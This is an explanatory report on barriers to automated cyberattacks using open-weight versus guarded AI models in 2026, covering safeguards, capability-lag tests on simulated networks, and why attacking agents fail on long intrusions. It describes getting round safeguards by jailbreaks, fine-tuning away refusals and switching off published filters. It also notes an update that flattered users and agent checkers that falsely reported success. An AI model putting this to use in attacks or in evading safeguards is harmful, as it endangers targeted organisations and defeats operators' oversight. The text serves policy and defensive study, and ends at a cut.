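# Barriers to automated cyberattacks with open-weight AI models and with guarded commercial services

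## What is being compared, and what counts as a barrier?

In an automated cyberattack, software does most of the work of trying to break into a computer system, network or device. Attackers have automated parts of the job for decades, with programs that scan for weak points and worms that copy themselves from machine to machine. In the 2020s, large AI models trained on text and code became able to read unfamiliar software, find mistakes in it and write programs that exploit them. Some of these models run only on their developers' servers, where customers use them over the internet, while others are free for anyone to download. AI companies, governments and security researchers disagree about how much that difference matters to someone planning an attack.

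A model can help an attacker as an adviser or as an agent. An adviser answers questions and drafts code, but a person carries out every step, so the attack moves at that person's pace. An agent uses software tools to take many steps towards a goal on its own. To turn a model into an agent, someone has to build a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools, memory and instructions, passes its commands to a real computer and returns the results. People and models have mostly shared the work. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites one AI developer's account of an intrusion in which the attacker used the developer's models to automate 80–90% of the effort, while people stepped in at the critical decisions. Automation is therefore a matter of degree, and it is useful to ask which decisions people still made in any reported attack.

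Most intrusions follow a similar course. The attacker looks over possible targets, learns what software they run, and finds a way in, such as a stolen password or a vulnerability, which is a software flaw that an outsider can use. A vulnerability is of little use without an exploit, the code that uses the flaw to gain access or control. The first machine is seldom the one the attacker wants, so the attacker then gains wider permissions, moves to other machines and keeps a way back in. The last step is theft, ransom or destruction. Failure at any step can end the attack, and there can be many steps. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has built a simulated corporate network, called a cyber range, in which a complete attack takes 32 steps. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that a human expert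 would need roughly 20 hours to complete it.

### Three ways of reaching a model

A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how it turns an input into an output. Anyone can download, run and modify the weights of an open-weight model. Most such models are not fully open source, because their developers keep back the training data and code. Models are usually compared as "open" or "closed", but Bengio and colleagues distinguish seven levels of access according to what the developer has released, from models that no outsider can use to models released with all their data and code. Who runs the computer that answers the requests matters at least as much for an attack, and there are three arrangements to compare on that basis.

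In a guarded service the model is closed, and users reach it only through the developer's systems, either in an app or through an API, which lets programs send requests to the model. Because every request passes through those systems, the developer can inspect it or have it checked by a classifier, a separate model that looks for signs of misuse in requests and answers. The developer can also refuse the request, close the account, or withdraw the model entirely. Sometimes a cloud company stands between the developer and the user. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), which announced a restricted model called Claude Mythos Preview, lists Amazon, Google and Microsoft platforms among the ways to reach it. The developer may still be able to monitor use through such platforms. In June 2026 SecurityBrief Asia reported that Anthropic would require 30-day retention of all traffic on its strongest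 class of models, including traffic through third-party services, partly to detect misuse spread over many requests. Business customers with confidential data tend to want none of it retained. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) describes a later compromise, which Anthropic says protects data as well as zero retention would and still lets the company police malicious use.

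Guarded services also differ from one another, even when they use the same model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two products share one underlying model. Anyone can buy Fable, which has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards. Organisations doing defensive security or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. This arrangement, known as trusted access, gives vetted users a model with fewer cyber restrictions than the public version. Since October 2026, Anthropic's vetting programme for security professionals has had three tiers.

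The developer of a guarded model, or a government with power over the developer, can cut off all access to it. The clearest case came on 12 June 2026, when the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including the company's own employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company had to disable both models for every customer to be sure of complying. By September a successor, Fable 5.1, was on general sale.

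The distinction between "open" and "closed" models obscures hosted open-weight models. Their weights are public, but instead of the user downloading them, a company runs them on its own machines and sells the answers over the internet. That company may be the developer or any other firm with enough hardware. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* shows how one model can pass through several arrangements in a fortnight. The Chinese developer put Kimi K3.1 Pro on its own apps and API in late October 2026 and promised the weights by 4 November. On 5 November, TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported that they were out. Moonshot had controlled the model as fully as Anthropic controls Fable until the weights were released, after which anybody could host it. Moonshot had followed the same order that summer with Kimi K3. It announced that model in mid-July,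 according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*. Hugging Face's *Upcoming release* (2026), a page on the site that distributes the weights, counted down to their release on 27 July.

In the middle case, requests arrive at the host's machines, so the host can run classifiers on them, keep records, decline to answer and close accounts. AISI writes that such measures "cannot be universally applied" once weights are public, but a single host can still apply all of them to its own customers. Bengio and colleagues describe experimental malicious programs that call an AI hosting service while they run. These are easy to disrupt because the provider can suspend the attacker's account, which cuts off the program's access to the model. But a banned user can take the same model to another host, and other hosts can keep serving the model even if its developer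 stops. Hosts also may not monitor for misuse, even though they can.

Self-hosting means running downloaded weights on hardware that the user owns or rents. Nobody else needs to see the requests. A firm that rents out the hardware can end the rental, but the user can move the weights elsewhere. Developers sometimes publish filters alongside their weights, but Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that these are trivial for the user to switch off. The remaining barrier is the model's trained tendency to decline harmful requests, which the user can often remove by fine-tuning (further training that changes the weights and so the model's behaviour).

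Nobody can recall a model's weights once they have been released. Casper and colleagues compare two releases by OpenAI. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, a closed model, then went back to the old version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users and encouraged self-harm. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month. Download sites can remove a model, which Bengio and colleagues consider a significant barrier to casual wrongdoers, though a determined person will find a copy somewhere. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that a developer can release a closed model's weights at any time but can never undo the release.

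The developer of an open-weight model can therefore act only before release. For example, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot said it had cut hacking data before releasing the weights. Developers accept the loss of control because open release has large benefits, including for defenders, who can run a model on their own premises, adapt it to their systems and keep sensitive data in-house.

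### Four barriers

An attacker who has chosen one of these arrangements still faces four kinds of barrier: the limits of the model's capability, the engineering needed around it, the computing power and money required, and safeguards that might block requests or expose the user. The target's own defences are a further obstacle, but every attacker faces them, whichever model they use.

Model capability is the ability to do the technical work, such as finding a flaw, writing an exploit for it, or working out what to try next from a confusing error message. Engineering is the work needed to get a model to use that ability reliably over a long attack. In early 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported that agents doing this work typically failed by running irrelevant commands, losing track of what they had already done, and being unable to recover from simple errors without human help. Better scaffolds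 and better models can each make up for some of these failures, so the two barriers are hard to separate in test results. AISI acknowledges this difficulty with its own cyber ranges. When a model stalls partway through, the record of its steps does not show whether it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to keep a long plan going.

Computing power and money matter even when the weights are free. Moonshot describes its recent models as "3T-class", meaning roughly three trillion weights, far more than an ordinary computer can hold. Tse and colleagues argue that the risk of misuse at the frontier comes mainly from well-resourced actors, because the largest open-weight models take so much computing power and expertise to run and fine-tune. The Chinese company Z.AI, one of the two organisations behind that framework, releases large open-weight models itself and has an interest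 in the conclusion. The argument also applies only to self-hosting, since a customer of a hosted model pays for the text that goes in and out and needs no special hardware.

However, that customer again has an operator, and so faces the fourth barrier, safeguards. These are measures meant to prevent misuse: trained refusals, classifiers, monitoring, access checks and bans. An attacker may try to get round them with a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards are meant to stop, without changing its weights. Self-hosting removes the operator, but the attacker must again pay for hardware, and much of the choice between arrangements depends on this trade-off.

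Few of the four barriers stop anyone outright. A barrier may delay attackers, as when a capability exists only in a guarded model and the first downloadable equivalent is months away. It may expose them, as when a provider keeps a month of traffic so that an investigator can later connect a request that went through with many others. Or it may only add a little work. AISI's testers met occasional refusals from DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model, and got past them with little trouble. An attacker who eventually gets an answer may still lose the account or leave a record that leads to an arrest, so the answer alone doesn't show that the safeguard failed.

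The effect also depends on who the attacker is, and a rule that stops a novice may make no difference to a state. A novice may be unable to build a scaffold or notice when the model makes a mistake, and would gain most from a service that does everything. A skilled individual can handle the software but may lack the hardware. A criminal group can rent machines and replace banned accounts as a business expense, and it can buy tools it cannot build. Bengio and colleagues report that underground markets already sell ready-made AI tools that reduce the skill an attack requires. States have their own engineers and computing power, and may worry more about exposure than price.

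Some barriers need clearing only once. Tse and colleagues note that after one person has fine-tuned a model for malicious use, the altered version can spread to many other people. A working scaffold is just as easy to copy. Computing power and a host's monitoring are recurring barriers, because every attack uses more computing power and every new account faces the monitoring again. If one skilled person can remove a barrier for everyone, it offers less protection than a test of how long that person took would suggest.

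### Marginal risk

Attackers already have conventional hacking tools, their own skills and older language models. For open-weight releases, Bengio and colleagues define marginal risk as the extent to which a release increases risk to society beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose. The comparison is between a world with the release and a world without it. Even a model whose output looks alarming adds nothing if a criminal could have found the same flaw just as quickly with an ordinary scanning program.

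Anthropic made an argument of this kind when it objected to the June order. The company understood that the government had learnt of a way to jailbreak Fable 5. It replied that the demonstration it had reviewed revealed a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without a jailbreak. If that is right, the demonstration showed almost no marginal risk. The same technique might still have unlocked abilities that other models lack. On that point, Anthropic could say only that no tester had yet found a universal jailbreak, one that works across a wide range of cyber tasks.

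The idea is hard to apply because nobody can observe the world without the release, and a rise in recorded attacks may come from AI assistance or simply from better detection. The baseline also changes, because each release becomes part of what attackers "could already do" when the next one is judged. A series of small increases in risk, each acceptable on its own, can therefore add up to a large one, a problem that Bengio and colleagues raise themselves.

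Marginal reasoning also applies to safeguards. When a guarded service refuses an attacker, it denies them only the advantage its model has over the best one they can use unsupervised. The refusal therefore protects very little when downloadable models already do the work well, but it may protect a great deal when only the newest closed models can do it. That protection lasts as long as the capability lag, which is the time between a closed model's release and the release of the first open-weight model to match it on a test.

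### The models

The table gives the main models by date of first release. "Open-weight" here means that both hosting and self-hosting are possible.

| Model | Developer | Date | Access arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | April 2026 | Guarded service, selected partners only |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | April 2026 | Guarded service |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | DeepSeek | April 2026 | Open-weight |
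| Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 | Anthropic | June, September and November 2026 | Guarded service, general sale |
| Claude Mythos 5, 5.1 and 5.2 | Anthropic | June, September and November 2026 | Guarded service, trusted access |
| GLM-5.2 | Z.AI | June 2026 | Open-weight |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | July 2026 | Developer's own service first, then open-weight |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI | October 2026; weights November 2026 | Developer's own service first, then open-weight |

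## How close are open-weight models to guarded ones at cyberattack tasks?

In most tests from the second half of 2026, the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones at offensive cyber work. Few such tests have been run, and some gave each model only ten attempts. The testers switched off the closed models' outer safeguards to measure what the models could do, regardless of what their developers allow the public to do with them.

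### Calculating the lag

An open-weight model's capability lag is the time between its release and that of the earliest closed model that scored as well on the same test. For example, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well on one set of tasks as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, so its lag on those tasks was four months. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag in days, using general benchmarks. Its count for 3 December 2026 put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind and Amazon's open-weight Ergo 177 days behind.

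On The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step simulated network, how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones depends heavily on what counts as catching up. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the network, in April 2026. Kimi K3 completed it in July, but only once in ten attempts. If a single success is enough, open-weight models caught up in three months, but Kimi K3's average progress was still far behind that of the leading closed models at the time.

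The lag also depends on which release date is used. Moonshot offered Kimi K3.1 Pro on its own service about two weeks before it published the weights, so the lag is that much longer if it is measured to the date people could download the model.

A lag in months also doesn't show how large the difference in ability is, because that depends on how fast closed models are improving. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* measures ability by the length of the tasks a model can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a human expert needs. For models released since 2024, that length has doubled every 5.7 months. GLM-5, an earlier open-weight model from Z.AI, was also 5.7 months behind the leading closed models, so it could handle tasks about half as long as they could. If closed models had been improving twice as fast, the same lag would have meant tasks about a quarter as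 long.

### The tests of mid-2026

AISI published its first estimate of the cyber lag in July 2026, using two kinds of test. The first consisted of 70 narrow tasks, each requiring a particular skill such as finding a software flaw, attacking a website, or working out what a program does without its source code. AISI grades the tasks by the experience a person would typically need. Eighteen suit a technical person who knows little about security, 25 suit an apprentice with one to three years in the field, 19 suit a practitioner with three to ten years, and eight suit an expert with more than ten. Each model had five attempts at every task, with up to 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) per attempt.

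At all four levels, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, both four months older. The comparison is least reliable at the top level, which had only eight expert tasks. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

The second test was The Last Ones, which simulates a company network of about 20 machines. AISI ran each model ten times, with a limit of 100 million tokens per run, and recorded the average number of steps completed. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 but then stalled, finishing level with Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is seven months older and was not among the leaders in cyber ability even when new, so V4-Pro's lag on long attacks must be more than seven months. AISI's headline figure of a four to seven month lag fits GLM-5.2 on both kinds of test,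 but V4-Pro only on the narrow tasks.

In earlier internal tests, AISI found that open-weight models released between January and September 2025 lagged by six to ten months. The gap seems to have narrowed since, although two new models are too few to establish a trend. AISI also warned that it could not predict from its July results whether open-weight models would repeat the leap that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made that spring.

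The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) separately tested GLM-5.2, running the downloaded weights on its own cloud servers, and reached nearly the same answer. Its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) relies mainly on two cyber benchmarks. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built the first, ExploitBench, from 41 real flaws in the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. The model receives a vulnerable copy of the engine and the official fix, and has to build the most powerful exploit it can. It earns partial credit for up to 16 milestones per flaw, from crashing the engine to running code of the attacker's choice. The second benchmark, CTF-Archive, contains 285 difficult "capture the flag" hacking puzzles.

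CAISI combines several benchmarks into one score using a method based on item response theory, which is used in educational testing to estimate the difficulty of questions and the ability of candidates at the same time. A 400-point lead on CAISI's scale multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten, so if one model has a 50% chance of solving a task, a model 400 points ahead has about a 91% chance. By this measure, GLM-5.2's cyber ability was similar to that of Opus 4.6, which is again a lag of four months. Its general ability was similar to that of GPT-5.2, from December 2025, which is a lag of six months.

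Scores on the individual benchmarks vary more than the combined score suggests. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4%, against 38.1% for Claude Opus 4.8, 40.7% for GPT-5.5 and 57.2% for Mythos Preview. On CTF-Archive, GLM-5.2 was closer to Opus 4.8, at 39.3% against 48.4%, and GPT-5.5 did better than Mythos Preview. The standard errors are about one percentage point on ExploitBench and three on CTF-Archive, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the larger differences.

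Later in July the two institutes jointly tested Kimi K3 in the days between its launch on Moonshot's service and the release of its weights. The way Moonshot hosted the model limited them to a few tests. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but fell well short of the leading US models. Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reports that Kimi K3 scored 32.2% on the exploit test, against an average of 76.2% for the top US models, which the institutes did not name.

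Partial credit understates that difference for an attacker who needs a finished exploit. Kimi K3 reached about a third of the milestones but did not achieve the last one, arbitrary code execution, on any of the 41 flaws. The leading US models achieved it on an average of 20 flaws.

The Decoder suggests a possible reason. Some developers use distillation, which means training a model partly on a stronger model's answers. Anthropic's classifiers block advanced offensive requests, so Claude's answers would include few good examples of exploit work. A model trained on them might match Claude on ordinary benchmarks but still be poor at exploits. This is a hypothesis, and the joint test did not examine how Moonshot trained Kimi K3.

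On The Last Ones, the average run reached step 11 with GLM-5.2, step 17 with Kimi K3 and step 28.5 with the leading US models. One of Kimi K3's ten runs completed all 32 steps, so the other nine averaged about 15. TechInformed points out that later steps take longer sequences of actions and more specialist knowledge. A model that stops at step 17 has therefore probably done less than half the work.

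Z.AI launched GLM-5.3 in mid-August, and Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) compared it favourably with US models. The research group Epoch AI was more reserved. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that GLM-5.3 led all open-weight models on Epoch's index of cyber capability, but only matched the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. GLM-5.3 can still do serious exploit work. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* dates the lag estimate to 16 October 2026 and lists an experiment from later that month in which GLM-5.3 turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits for six releases, before users had received the updates.

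Epoch AI and CAISI disagree about whether open-weight models are closer to guarded ones on cyber tasks than in general. Epoch AI found an average general lag of four months in the first part of 2026, which is shorter than the lag it found for cyber tasks. CAISI found the opposite for GLM-5.2, which lagged by four months on cyber tasks and six months overall. The two groups used different benchmarks and tested different models, so there is no good reason yet to think that cyber ability reaches open-weight models unusually fast or slowly.

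### The December comparison

In December, AISI answered the question it had left open in July. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that an open-weight model had reached the level of a closed model released after the spring leap. Mythos 5 came out in June 2026 and was no longer Anthropic's most capable model, but AISI used it to represent the closed frontier in June. Kimi K3.1 Pro came out about four and a half months after Mythos 5. AISI concluded that the gap had broadly held, while open-weight models had become more capable.

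In *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests*, Faisal (2026) describes three new simulated networks that AISI used, all better protected than The Last Ones. The first, Doing Life, is a small company network that follows baseline security guidance and has real-time antivirus on every machine. The model starts inside the network, has to complete 23 steps, and can use up to 200 million tokens per attempt. Kimi K3.1 Pro completed the attack in three of ten attempts and reached step 20 on average. Mythos 5 completed it in two of ten and reached step 19 on average.

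Kimi K3.1 Pro succeeded in three of ten runs and Mythos 5 in two, a difference too small to show that Kimi K3.1 Pro is the better attacker. If runs are independent and a model has the same chance of success each time, the 95% confidence interval for that chance is about 7% to 65% for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 3% to 56% for Mythos 5. The interval excludes success rates that would make the observed result too unlikely. For Kimi K3.1 Pro, three or more successes would have a probability of only 2.5% if the true rate were about 7%, as would three or fewer if it were about 65%.

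The two intervals overlap almost completely. Even if both models had a true success rate of 25%, ten runs of each would give different numbers of successes about 80% of the time. If one model succeeded in two of ten runs, the other would need eight successes for the difference to be significant at the usual 5% level. The result is compatible with equal ability, but also with either model being twice as reliable as the other. Their similar average progress is some evidence that they are close. According to Faisal, AISI itself cautions that samples of this size cannot rule out modest differences.

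In a harder version, Doing Life Advanced, the model starts outside the network with no passwords and can see only a deliberately vulnerable website. Kimi K3.1 Pro completed the attack in one of ten attempts. Mythos 5 never completed it but got as far as step 21 of 23. The two models' average performance was again comparable.

The third network, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls and no route planted for the attacker to find. Kimi K3.1 Pro and Mythos 5 each failed in all 12 attempts. A week earlier, AISI had reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved the same network in every completed run. EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11, before an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped its twelfth run. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

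A dozen runs are enough to establish a difference here because the 95% intervals don't overlap. The interval is zero to about 26% for no successes in 12 runs, and about 74% to 100% for 12 successes. However, Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start, so the comparison with Kimi K3.1 Pro may not be quite like for like.

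In December 2026, an open-weight model matched the closed frontier of June but was far behind the closed frontier of December. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects that open-weight models will probably reach the current closed frontier in 2027 (Martin, 2026, *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*). Assuming a steady lag between closed and open-weight models would give the same forecast, but nobody has yet observed how long an ability like the one shown on Zero Energy takes to spread to open-weight models.

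Constantin reported that Moonshot cut back on hacking data, but Kimi K3.1 Pro still matched Mythos 5 on these networks. A long attack relies heavily on general skills, such as writing code and running computers, which a developer can hardly remove from a model it sells to programmers. The result might differ for exploit development, which was Kimi K3's weakest area in July and which AISI did not test in December.

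### Why the estimates differ

The published estimates are close together, considering how differently the testers worked.

| Test | Open-weight model | Closed model or level it matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, narrow tasks | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| AISI, narrow tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| AISI, The Last Ones | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
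| AISI, The Last Ones | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Below Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |
| CAISI, combined cyber score | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* | GLM-5 | Closed frontier | 5.7 months |
| Barry, cyber index | GLM-5.3 | Closed frontier | 6–7 months |
| AISI, three newer networks | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 | About 4.5 months |

The size of the gap depends a good deal on the kind of task. In tests by the same institute in the same month, GLM-5.2 was four months behind on narrow tasks and almost seven on a long attack. A model can have every skill an attack requires and still fail to use them in sequence, which depends as much on planning as on hacking. The gap can also differ between two sets of short tasks. CAISI's earlier evaluation of the open-weight model Kimi K2 Thinking also listed scores for OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss and Anthropic's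 closed Claude Opus 4. Gpt-oss scored slightly higher than Opus 4 on the Cybench benchmark (49.5% against 46.9%) but far lower on CVE-Bench (42.2% against 66.7%).

Changing a model's token limit can move its score by more than the lag between open-weight and closed models. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* gave GPT-5.3-Codex a budget of ten million tokens for the tasks it had failed, and the length of task it could complete half the time rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5. That is about 1.8 doublings, equivalent to ten months of progress at one doubling every 5.7 months. A tester who gave one model a much larger budget than the other could therefore make the lag look far larger or smaller than it is. Equal limits are fairer, but they still favour whichever model works better within that budget. AISI checked for this on its narrow tasks by raising the limit to 50 million tokens and using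 its full set of 96, and the open-weight models still matched the same closed ones.

Most testers do little to get the best performance from an open-weight model. AISI did no special tuning in July and thinks it slightly underestimated what the open-weight models could do. Small adjustments can matter, as in CAISI's mathematics tests, where GLM-5.2 scored 5–10% lower without a short instruction from Z.AI on how to format its answers. CAISI also left the model's trained refusals in place, as it did for the closed models. A skilled user who has downloaded the weights has time to adjust the model and its scaffold for a single purpose, so the real lag for that user may be shorter than the measured one.

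How large the gap looks depends on the closed model chosen for comparison. On ExploitBench, Kimi K3 was six points behind the score CAISI had recorded for Opus 4.8 and 44 points behind the unnamed leaders in the joint test. Open-weight models look nearly level with closed ones in the first comparison and a generation behind in the second. Measuring the gap in months avoids this problem only if the tester has tried enough closed models to find the one that matches the open-weight model's performance.

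Epoch's and AISI's estimates may differ partly because they count back from different dates. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, summarise Epoch's finding as today's best open-weight model scoring about the same as the top closed models of six to seven months ago. If "today" means October, those closed models date from March or April. Z.AI launched GLM-5.3 four or five months later, in August, so the two estimates would agree closely under AISI's method of comparing release dates. If Epoch instead counted back from GLM-5.3's launch, its estimate remains at the upper end of AISI's.

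### Networks that nobody defends

None of AISI's simulated networks has a security team. The Last Ones also has no defensive tools, an attacker isn't penalized for setting off alerts, and the designers planted a route to the goal. The newer networks correct some of this: both versions of Doing Life have antivirus and hardened settings, the advanced version requires the attacker to break in from outside, and Zero Energy has no planted route. But in all of them a model can keep making detectable mistakes until it runs out of tokens, whereas a company that monitors its network might cut off its access after the first one.

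These tests therefore do not show how often the models would succeed against a well-defended organisation, and Martin quotes AISI making the same point about the two Doing Life networks. The published results also do not show how active defence would change the lag between open-weight and closed models. If newer closed models are also harder to detect, active defence would widen the lag. If all models are equally easy to detect, defenders might stop all of them early, and the lag would not matter.

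Many real networks have weak defences. AISI and CAISI concluded from Kimi K3's one complete run that the model could attack small, vulnerable company systems on its own if someone directed it and gave it initial access. The tests also leave out the human help that real attackers can provide, so they may understate the danger in that respect. A person who steps in when the model gets stuck might turn a run that ends at step 20 into a complete attack.

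### Closed models with their safeguards off

The public cannot use the versions of the closed models tested in these comparisons. CAISI tested the US models' capabilities with system-level safeguards, such as classifiers, disabled so that refusals would not lower their scores. AISI also tested Mythos 5 and the two Astra models with safeguards off, but it tested Kimi K3.1 Pro as Moonshot had released it, through an API. The Decoder describes the abilities such tests reveal in US models as nearly impossible to reach through public interfaces.

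The lag therefore does not measure how much more a guarded service would help an ordinary user with an attack. In December 2026, someone without trusted access can use Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is roughly as capable as Mythos 5 and refused none of AISI's tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra is much more capable, but its public version has safeguards. If those safeguards blocked every offensive request, Kimi K3.1 Pro would be more useful for an attack despite being months behind. The user would get the full advantage of the newer model only if the safeguards blocked nothing. The real difference lies between these extremes and depends on how well the safeguards withstand attempts to get round them.

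Testing with safeguards off is still the right method for estimating how soon an ability that exists only behind a company's controls will be available without them. It also more closely matches the access of people who face fewer restrictions, such as a developer's own staff or a security firm with trusted access.

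## What does it take to make an attacking agent reliable?

Like AISI, the security-testing company Irregular found GLM-5.2 weaker on long attacks than on short tasks. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that the model solved three short tasks that required several stages of exploitation, low-level debugging, and a change of approach when the first idea failed. It solved none of the company's multistage scenarios, often completing the reconnaissance or an early break-in but not the remaining stages. Irregular placed the model's overall ability in a similar range to that of GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but all three did better on the long scenarios. It concluded that GLM-5.2's main weakness was sustaining an attack, since its techniques were about as sophisticated as those of the other models.

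### How small errors add up

Suppose an attack has 32 steps, like AISI's The Last Ones, and any mistake ends the run. If an agent has the same independent chance p of getting each step right, its chance of finishing is p³². An agent that gets 98% of steps right finishes about 52% of its runs, and one that gets 95% right finishes about 19%. A test of single steps might barely tell these two agents apart. To finish 90% of its runs, an agent would need to get about 99.7% of steps right.

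In *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, GPT-5.3-Codex completed tasks of about three hours half the time. If the risk of failure is constant throughout a task, the model would succeed 90% of the time on tasks of about 27 minutes.

These figures are only a guide, because real agents retry. If an agent gets each step right 95% of the time and can make an independent second attempt, it passes each step 99.75% of the time and completes all 32 about 92% of the time. But if the second attempt rests on the same misunderstanding as the first, it hardly improves the agent's chances. An agent that misreads the network early on may also fail at every later step that depends on that reading. A model that lacks an essential skill will stop at the same point in every run, however well it does on other steps.

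AISI could not tell whether its runs stalled because of weak hacking skill or weak long-term planning, and the cause affects how long the barrier will last. Better general-purpose models would fix weak planning, but weak hacking skill might persist until a developer trains a model with more security knowledge.

### Where long runs break down

*Beyond End-to-End Success* (Shao, Fang and colleagues, 2026) separated the two explanations by adding checkpoints to small simulated tasks. In one task, the agent had to find a piece of information, complete some intermediate steps, and then use the information. Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older Google model, succeeded in only five of 15 runs. In nine of the ten failed runs it never found the information, so it could not have forgotten it, although the overall result looks like a failure of memory. In a larger follow-up, it completed 97.6% of the runs in which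 it found the information.

The newer Gemini 3.7 Flash had the opposite problem. It almost always found the information but completed only 36% of those runs. In the control runs, where the researchers gave no useful hint, it finished the whole task 44% of the time, compared with 64% for the older model.

Agents typically lose track during long tasks. *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* (2026) analyses 200 failed runs, 40 from each of five systems. In short tasks, the agent often had the right idea but issued a malformed command or misused a tool. Beyond about five steps, agents mostly failed because they committed too early to one line of attack, or completed individual stages but then lost the information that connected them. *Autonomous Adversary* (2026) reports that even models that accept very long inputs lose track and repeat work as a result. It compares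 the agents to junior staff following explicit instructions.

*Where Cyber Agents Struggle* (Lohrasbi, Mamun and colleagues, 2026) examines tool use, checking and recovery more closely. The researchers ran six models through two simulated company intrusions with no active defenders. The agents worked from a human expert's list of subtasks, from a list they wrote themselves, or with full autonomy. A panel of five other models then assessed what had limited the best run from each combination.

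In the first intrusion, the panels most often faulted agents that followed the expert's list for badly constructed commands, which they cited in 18 of 30 judgments. When agents wrote their own lists, the panels cited unsupported assumptions in 25 of 30 judgments. For example, an agent might plan around access it had never obtained. The expert's list seems to have supplied much of the planning, leaving tool use as the main source of trouble, although the study was not designed to prove cause and effect.

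Each agent also used a second instance of the same model to check whether a step had worked. A separate judge rated how cautious the checkers' explanations were, from zero to one. The average was 0.92 when the checker reported failure and 0.70 when it reported success. Some checkers assumed a program was working because it had started. A false report of success is especially harmful to a long attack, because the agent bases its next steps on it.

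Recovery got worse as the agents took over more of the planning. In the first intrusion, for the four models the researchers compared most closely, the panels saw no meaningful change of approach in five of 20 judgments with the expert's list, 15 of 20 with lists the agents wrote themselves, and all 20 under full autonomy. Agents often changed the command or the tool but kept the mistaken assumption behind it, so calculations that treat retries as independent overestimate the chance of success. In the second intrusion, even the expert's list did not help, and no agent reached the last three of the ten subtasks.

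These results come from a few selected runs of 2025 models, judged by other models, so they are better evidence of what kinds of failure occur than of how common each kind is. Shao and colleagues found much better recovery on a simpler test that always offered a workable alternative, with all 30 runs succeeding.

Agents seldom give up when they are lost. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) found that on ordinary programming tasks, the median failed run produced 1.6 to 2.0 times as much text as the median successful one. But AISI found that models solved about 8% of its tasks only when it raised their budget from 10 million to 50 million tokens, so someone supervising an agent can't easily tell from the length of a run whether it is lost or about to succeed.

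Unfamiliar targets are harder still, because the agent has to work out what it is dealing with before it can apply its skills. Irregular's FrontierCyber tests use current commercial software and hardware with no planted flaws. GLM-5.2 wrote custom tools and investigated odd behaviour in those targets but solved none of them. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI's much stronger guarded model solved 86 of 226, against 34 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but that neither solved any in the hardest category.

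### GLM-5.3 on long scenarios

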